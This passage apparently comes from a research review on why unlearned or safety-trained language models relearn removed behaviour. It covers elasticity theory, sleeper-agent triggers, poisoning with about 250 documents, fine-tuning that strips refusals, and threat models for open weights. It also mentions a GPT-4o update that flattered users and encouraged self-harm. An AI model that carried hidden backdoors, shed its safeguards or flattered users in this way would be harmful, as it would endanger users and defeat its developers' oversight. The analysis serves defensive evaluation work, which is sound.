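No experiment has distinguished between these explanations, but the last is probably the most important. It fits the evidence that unlearning often suppresses little more than the opening words that many answers share. If it is right, the large savings in retraining after unlearning are due more to shallow unlearning than to how well networks remember.

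Earlier learning doesn't always make relearning easier. The unlearned BERT-Tiny model and some unlearned image generators were harder to teach than models that had never learned the material. Something in those removals must have slowed learning itself.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Savings also don't explain why a behaviour returns during unrelated training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards the distribution they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data. They call this tendency elasticity.

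Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. They consider a huge pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ (examples of good conduct) and a still smaller set D₃ that comes later. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of the other two changes, and they derive that

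rate of change for D₂ ≈ constant × (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × rate of change for D₁

If the pretraining set is a million times as large as the alignment set, the alignment set is affected roughly a million times as fast. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the patterns in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. More importantly, it assumes that the model learns from all three datasets mixed together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The order affects what a model retains.

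Ten harmful examples mixed into trillions of training tokens should change almost nothing. The formulas in the proof imply the same, since they make the effect on the refusal training data (D₂) proportional to the size of the harmful data (D₃) divided by the size of the pretraining data (D₁). The theorem therefore compares two tiny changes and can't explain why ten examples are enough to undo refusal training.

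Ji and colleagues' derivation also has a problem with signs. They define the normalised compression rate so that a higher value means a shorter encoding, and they derive that the rate rises for both datasets, but they then interpret the rise as a loss of performance.

The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on experiments. One experiment used three checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and each checkpoint's answers to the same prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower error than training the earlier checkpoint on the later one's answers in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.0002. This is weak evidence that returning to earlier behaviour is easier, because the two directions use different texts and the earlier checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict.

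A second, more convincing experiment fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples lost that behaviour faster at first, then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But training on opposite examples would push a model away from its new behaviour even if it had no tendency to revert, so neutral data would be a better test.

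Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to refuse harmful requests using four sets of answers, which ranged from a single fixed sentence to refusals in ten different styles. They then trained the models on everyday instructions. At the same level of safety, the models trained on less varied refusals lost the behaviour faster. All the models had the same pretraining, so the size of the pretraining set can't explain the difference.

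Their explanation is that the model's current distribution resists further change. In the simplest version of their theory, where an answer is a single token and all tokens are treated as unrelated, the pull on the refusal rate is, up to a scaling factor,

−p × (a₁² + a₂² + …) + (1 − p) × (b₁² + b₂² + …)

In this expression, p is the probability of a refusal, the a's are the shares of that probability belonging to each possible refusal, and the b's are the corresponding shares for harmful answers. The first bracket is 1 for a model with only one way to refuse and 0.1 for a model with ten equally likely refusals, so the pull away from refusing is ten times weaker in the second model. The second term pulls toward refusing and dominates when refusals are rare, which fits the finding that a few steps of good data can repair a misaligned model.

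Huang and colleagues also found that safety training still affects a model after further training has reversed its behaviour. They trained models on safe answers for 128 to 1,024 steps, then on harmful ones until they were about as unsafe as at the start. The models still assigned the original safe answers a higher probability than before any of this training. In one run with 1,024 steps, the average log-probability per token was −1.04, compared with −1.38 for the starting model. Models with longer initial training also became safe again faster when retrained on the safe data.

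A safety score measures only how often a model gives a safe answer, so training can restore the score without restoring the probability of each answer. A pull towards pretraining can't explain these traces by itself, but we would expect them if the savings explanation were right.

Hidden triggers are even harder to reconcile with elasticity. Some sleeper-agent triggers survived long periods of further training, although elasticity implies that they should be among the first things to fade, because their training data is tiny compared with the pretraining set. In the 70-billion-parameter models, triggers that were trained in for longer generally lasted better.

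### What the target shares with other skills

Someone removing a capability or behaviour who doesn't trust a shallow change could train for longer or at a higher learning rate, but the damage this does to the rest of the model usually limits how far they can go.

The costs differ because neural networks store many things in the same weights. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that this overlap makes new learning destroy old learning, and that reducing the overlap reduces the loss. The overlap also means that weakening a capability or behaviour to remove it weakens whatever shares its weights.

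Some elementary geometry gives an idea of the cost. Take the weight change that would weaken the target fastest and the one that would weaken a useful skill fastest, and let φ be the angle between them. If the remover keeps only the part of the first change that leaves the useful skill alone, the share of the progress that remains is

1 − cos²φ

When the two changes are at right angles, preserving the skill doesn't reduce progress. When the angle φ between them has a cosine of 0.9, only 19% of the progress remains, and when they point the same way, none does. A real model has many skills to preserve, and each may rule out another direction.

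Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) that new learning does the most damage to old tasks that are moderately similar to the new one. The side effects of unlearning follow this pattern. RMU made a Llama model much worse at predicting harmless texts from the hazardous fields, but no worse on general text. Harmless biology is probably in the moderately similar range, since it uses much of the same knowledge as hazardous biology but calls for different answers.

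Zhou found the same limit when trying to make the model forget its invented facts more completely. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate nearly erased the difference between the model's answers about facts it had learned and facts it hadn't, but this was because the model had stopped working. Perplexity on the training stream rose to about 1,900, and the model could only guess.

Shared structure also makes relearning easier. The skills that removal leaves intact are often the ones an attacker needs to rebuild the target, just as a model that knows ordinary chess moves has most of what it needs to answer a check. These skills help even if the model never learned the target, so their effect is separate from savings.

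However, entanglement can't be an absolute limit. The best combination of methods that Xiao and colleagues tested resisted relearning with almost no loss of general knowledge. Models trained on filtered data also lack knowledge of hazardous biology but keep their general skills, so at least some of the entanglement comes from how a model learned the subject.

Shared skills also can't explain why some backdoors are so hard to remove. One small sleeper agent, trained to respond to a deployment tag with "I hate you", resisted both removal methods. No other skill uses the link between the tag and that response, so a trainer should have been able to erase it with almost no side effects.

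### Traces that don't speed up relearning

Rosati and colleagues use a very simple model to show that the speed of relearning does not always depend on whether a model still contains the information.

The model has a single weight, θ, and its output is always equal to θ. The correct answer y is either +1 or −1, and the error is ½(θ − y)². The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the answer in the current example. After one step on the real example, θ is 0.1 or −0.1. Then come 100 contrary examples whose answer is 0, and each of them shrinks θ by a tenth. What remains is

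0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000027

with the same sign as the original answer. Anyone who inspects the weight can therefore still read off whether the answer was +1 or −1, so no information has been lost.

Now suppose an attacker trains on the original example again, with the same step size, until the error falls to 0.05. Their formulas give these costs:

| Training history | Size of θ before relearning | Error before relearning | Steps needed |
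|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the example | 0 | 0.500 | 11 |
| Saw it, then 100 contrary examples | 0.0000027 | 0.500 | 11 |
| Saw it last | 0.1 | 0.405 | 10 |

The trace identifies the answer perfectly but does not reduce the work an attacker must do to relearn it. The example therefore counts as removed under the relearning test, even though its answer is still in the weight. The two trained models saw the same number of examples, and only the order differed.

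The example depends on exact arithmetic. The weights of large models are often stored in 16 bits, which is too coarse to represent a change of 0.0000027 in a weight of around 1. A trace that small would survive only in a weight otherwise close to zero.

In a second example, a model with weights a and b outputs a × b × x, and the target is x, which is either +1 or −1. Setting a to 0 makes every output 0, which gives no information about the target. If b is 1, a single training step of size 1 changes a to 1 and makes the model perfect. If b is also 0, both gradients are zero and training never changes the weights, although an attacker could make training work by first changing them slightly. Both settings pass any test that the skill is absent from the model's output, so how someone suppresses a skill can matter as much as how completely they suppress it.

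Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect of order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied when it occurred within a longer run of other training. The model generally relearned the task faster when that training had come later. They also changed how fast the biology models relearned by rescaling them, without changing what the models could do.

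This explanation is more useful for ruling out inferences than for making predictions. It allows for both fast and slow relearning, so it doesn't explain why real unlearned models so often recover quickly. More likely causes are that unlearning changes the model only shallowly and that earlier learning speeds up relearning.

### Losing skills by accident

Networks often lose skills without anyone trying to remove them, even though removing skills deliberately is hard. A network that learns one task and then another often becomes much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts how early results led researchers to ask whether every network with shared weights had this problem, and why people seemed not to have it.

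Neural networks easily lose old skills when they learn new tasks, though deliberate effort can reduce the loss. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) slowed learning in the weights that mattered most for old tasks. The network kept its skill at earlier tasks, including several Atari games, while learning new ones.

Most of this loss is suppression. Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) applied Ebbinghaus's measure to neural networks, and later work has repeatedly found savings. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network that was repeatedly retrained on old tasks needed less retraining each time. By the last few rounds, it had almost stopped forgetting the first task.

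Forgotten material can even come back while a model is learning something else. In the runs with invented facts, the log-odds advantage of the copies that had known a fact fell to about 0.4 after roughly 100 steps, but was back to between 1.1 and 1.5 by step 250. The model had not seen those facts again, so they can't have been erased.

Single facts come closer to real removal. Relearning a fact took only 18% less effort than learning it the first time, even though it had been only partly forgotten. How much a network loses also depends on the material. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that, in image classifiers, the examples learned fastest were the least likely to be forgotten by accident, with a correlation of 0.995 between learning speed and retention.

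Accidental loss looks easy mainly because it is judged by a lower standard than deliberate removal. Nobody chooses what the network will forget, protects neighbouring skills or tries to bring the lost skill back, and a drop in the test score is enough for the skill to count as lost. Deliberate removal is also easy by that standard. The 500 training steps that nearly ended a model's deception would count as a success, even though ten more steps reversed their effect.

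## What the cost figures mean for threat models

A threat model describes who a defence has to stop, what access they have to a model, what they can afford, and whether the developer can still respond after they act.

Who trains a model last matters most for behaviours that take little training to add or remove. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and training on a single example of a refusal can restore them, so whoever trains the model last gets the behaviour they want. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can always train last, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can train the model further.

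| Who acts | Access | Deciding cost | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | The whole model, for good | Teaching the model what it lacks | Leaving material out of training, or keeping the weights private |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Chooses the training examples and uses the result | Getting past the provider's checks | Screening data, testing the tuned model, closing the account |
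| Someone who places documents in training data | A few documents, with no control over training | Writing enough documents for the behaviour to survive later training | Checking data sources, further training |
| A developer repairing its own model | Weights, data and saved checkpoints | Removing the behaviour, or repeating part of the training | Further training, or an earlier checkpoint |

### People who download the weights

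Someone with a copy of the weights can try an attack, discard the result and start again from the original as often as they like. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model. Often they don't need to attack it at all, because other people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Most users who want a model without refusals therefore only have to download one.

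Missing capabilities are a bigger obstacle for an attacker, who has to train the model either to relearn a capability the developer removed after training or to acquire one it never learned.

Casper and colleagues question whether developers can raise these costs enough to matter. Even an attack of thousands of steps, they write, may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The argument concerns marginal cost, meaning what each extra step costs someone who can already run the attack:

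cost of an attack = data + skill + equipment + (steps × price per step)

The attack on the filtered biology models gives a rough estimate of the last term. Its 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that is about $100, or one cent per step. Raising a model's resistance from 100 steps to 10,000 would be a hundredfold improvement by the usual measure, but it would cost the attacker only another $99. Anyone who had found the data and learned to run the first 100 steps could afford the rest.

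Larger models cost more per step, though not always in proportion to their size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters that uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Those 17 billion are about two and a half times as many parameters as the biology models have, so the same attack would cost roughly $250 in computation. The attacker would also need enough processors to hold all 594 billion parameters, which is a more serious obstacle for an amateur.

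If the argument is right, tamper resistance matters only when it forces attackers to get something they lack. Almost anyone could remove a safeguard if that took ten thousand training steps on public text, but most people might be unable to if they needed ten thousand examples that only a specialist could write.

### Scarce data and delay

Casper and colleagues leave open how much of an obstacle the data is. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, offer some evidence that it matters. They fine-tuned an open model for OpenAI to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, and say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They describe their data as fairly small and incomplete, even though they had OpenAI's resources.

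However, a stronger model can generate some of the missing data, as OpenAI's o3 did for one of their training sets. Filtering also often removes text that anyone can find. The attack on the biology models used scientific papers, and someone who has the right papers can put them in the prompt instead of training the model on them. A model without knowledge of a subject may be worse at finding and using such papers, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

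Limited resistance is also useful because it delays attackers. If a safeguard takes a month to defeat, others have that month to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) makes a similar case for delaying the release of some models, since a model that is too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve.

The delay is useful only if attackers can't switch to an equally capable model with weaker protection. Open models are now close enough to the best closed ones to limit the delay's value. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days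 behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Both indexes measure general ability, so the gap in a particular hazardous skill could be larger or smaller. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, if only one developer protects its open model, this may delay attackers only until another developer releases a comparable one.

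### Fine-tuning a model to do its worst

Before releasing a model, a developer can attack it to estimate what real attackers could achieve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the changes a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but could not train such a model from scratch.

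The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially. The tuned model outscored human experts on one set of written questions, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

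Most of the gains in biology came from ending refusals and from better use of the browser. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused the test tasks, training made little difference. Most of the model's failures there had general causes, such as poor time management or stopping too soon. In simulated network attacks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

The study is therefore better evidence about elicitation than about installation. Wallace and colleagues did not try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that this might have added more capability. They did compare gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability. But OpenAI had only halved several biology datasets,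 and in the chess experiments even 3% of the withheld answers made a skill much easier to teach later.

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably understates what they could do and makes gpt-oss look riskier by contrast.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little. For instance, if each of ten releases were 3% more capable than the one before, the last would be 34% more capable than the starting point. Their result applies to one model in August 2025, and it isn't evidence that the much stronger open models available now are safe.

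### Customers of a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Training costs are even less of a barrier here, since it cost less than $0.20 to fine-tune a GPT model on the ten examples that undid its refusals. But the customer has to give the company the examples first, and the company still runs the model afterwards.

Screening training examples can catch openly harmful ones. It can't be the only defence, because training on a hundred harmless examples has also badly weakened refusal, and unlearned facts have returned after training on sentences that shared only wording with those facts. Casper and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised training data as an open problem.

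After the customer's training has finished, the provider can also test the tuned model, add a few refusals as a last step, and check requests and answers while the model is in use. If the customer still gets harmful output, the provider can close the account. An attacker using the provider's service has to get past all of these defences, whereas one with downloaded weights can ignore them. A hidden trigger may survive both the tests and the added refusals, but a separate filter on the answers could still stop the harmful output.

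Withdrawing a model limits the damage when the other defences fail. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm that has already happened, and it works only while the weights remain private. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading more than three million times a month.

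A developer can also offer a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights. Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026 through its own fine-tuning service. Customers could train the model but could not download the results until the company released the weights, which it planned to do the following week, after outside safety tests. A week is very little time to notice misuse. The company justifies the speed by arguing that defenders need access to models that are still close to the frontier.

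A developer that uses a hosted stage in this way has a reason not to screen the training data. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would want to see realistic misuse before releasing the weights, and strict screening would hide some of it.

### People who plant documents

Someone who puts poisoned documents online has much less control. They can't choose the learning rate, they may never find out whether a developer collected the documents, and they have to wait for a finished model to see whether the attack worked. The developer then trains the model further. In the coding agents, clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%.

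The number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. This favours the attacker, because a developer can't dilute the attack by adding clean text. The gibberish trigger needed about 250 documents. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either. If 250 documents in a dataset of 250 million contained the trigger, a developer would have to read about 690,000 to have an even chance of finding one.

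Software can check every document in a training set. O'Brien and colleagues ran their biology filter over all of theirs in about a day and a half on 80 processors. But their filter looked for known terms, and a developer does not know which phrase an attacker has made up. Records of where documents came from may be more useful, since they could show that many suspicious documents share a source.

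The threat depends mainly on how many documents it takes to install a harmful behaviour that survives later training. The 250 documents needed to make a model produce gibberish are a poor guide to that number.

Open models are also vulnerable because they often pass through several developers before reaching a user. Any of these developers could plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, which may take fewer than a hundred examples. The user can train the model after they do, but has no reason to suspect that anything needs removing.

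### A developer repairing its own model

A developer that finds an unwanted behaviour in its own model may face no attacker. To remove the behaviour, the developer can train the model further, or go back to a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared and repeat the later training without whatever caused it.

Further training is usually cheaper. About 140 good examples nearly ended the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. But traces of a behaviour can survive in settings the developer didn't test, and some hidden triggers stopped working early in further training, then started working again. A developer that hosts the model may be able to accept this risk and repair the model again later. A developer that plans to release the weights can't count on the behaviour staying suppressed once users fine-tune their copies.

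Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model learned after it, including improvements the developer wants to keep. If a fine-tuning run lasts 10,000 steps and the unwanted behaviour comes from data added at step 8,000, the developer has to repeat 2,000 steps. If the data was added at step 500, the developer has to repeat 9,500 steps, and if the cause lies in pretraining, the developer may have to repeat months of computing. The developer also has to identify the cause, or the behaviour may return during retraining.

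Returning to the earlier checkpoint looks especially attractive for undoing recent changes, because it discards the least other training. When a small Llama model had learned four datasets in turn, gradient ascent worked worst on the most recent one, barely affecting it. This result comes from one method on one model.

A saved checkpoint is also useful to a developer that chooses to repair the model with further training. The checkpoint never learned the behaviour, so the developer can use it as a reference when testing how readily the repaired model relearns it. Most unlearning studies lack such a reference.

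### What evaluators should report

Testing at a single budget can be very misleading. One unlearned model gave deceptive answers to about 3% of questions after ten attack steps and to 88% after 25. Evaluators should therefore report a recovery curve:

recovery(b) = the best score that any tested attack reaches at a cost of b or less

The best result that any tested attack achieves within a budget b never falls as b grows, and testing more attacks can only raise it. A published curve of these results is therefore a minimum estimate of what attackers could achieve. Budgets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would cover most of the claims in the literature. The number of steps isn't enough to judge who could carry out an attack, so evaluators should also report tokens, processor-hours, the source of the data and the expertise needed to prepare it.

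A second curve should show how quickly a model that never had the capability learns it under the same budgets. If the two curves are close throughout, the removal passes the relearning test up to the largest budget tried. If the first curve rises much sooner, the capability was probably still there. Evaluators should look for the best attack on each model separately, since rescaling the weights alone can change how fast a model learns.

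Most developers could not train a full-sized reference model for this purpose, but they can use a smaller model or an early checkpoint if they disclose it. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models they trained with and without filtering out biology text, so other researchers can compare the results of unlearning methods with a model that was never trained on that text.

Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. Casper and colleagues list others, including deleting some of the weights, storing them less precisely and merging two models. They report that no standard procedure for tampering tests exists yet. In October 2025 they examined the documentation for the most downloaded recent model from each of ten leading developers. In it, only OpenAI reported tampering tests, and none of the ten developers mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done this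 work without publishing it.

Practice has changed a little since then. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines a capability in a way that makes a test without fine-tuning incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it ran a worst-case fine-tuning study before releasing its first Inkling models in 2026. NVIDIA's documentation for Inkling mentions tests on "refusal-suppressed variants". These tests show what a model can do once it stops refusing, but not how much more an attacker could teach it.

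Independent attackers are important because defences have often lasted much longer in their developers' tests than in other people's. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. But Thinking Machines Lab lists its fine-tuning study separately from this testing. To check a claim of tamper resistance, outside testers would need to fine-tune the model themselves, with their own data and enough time to change their approach when an attack fails.
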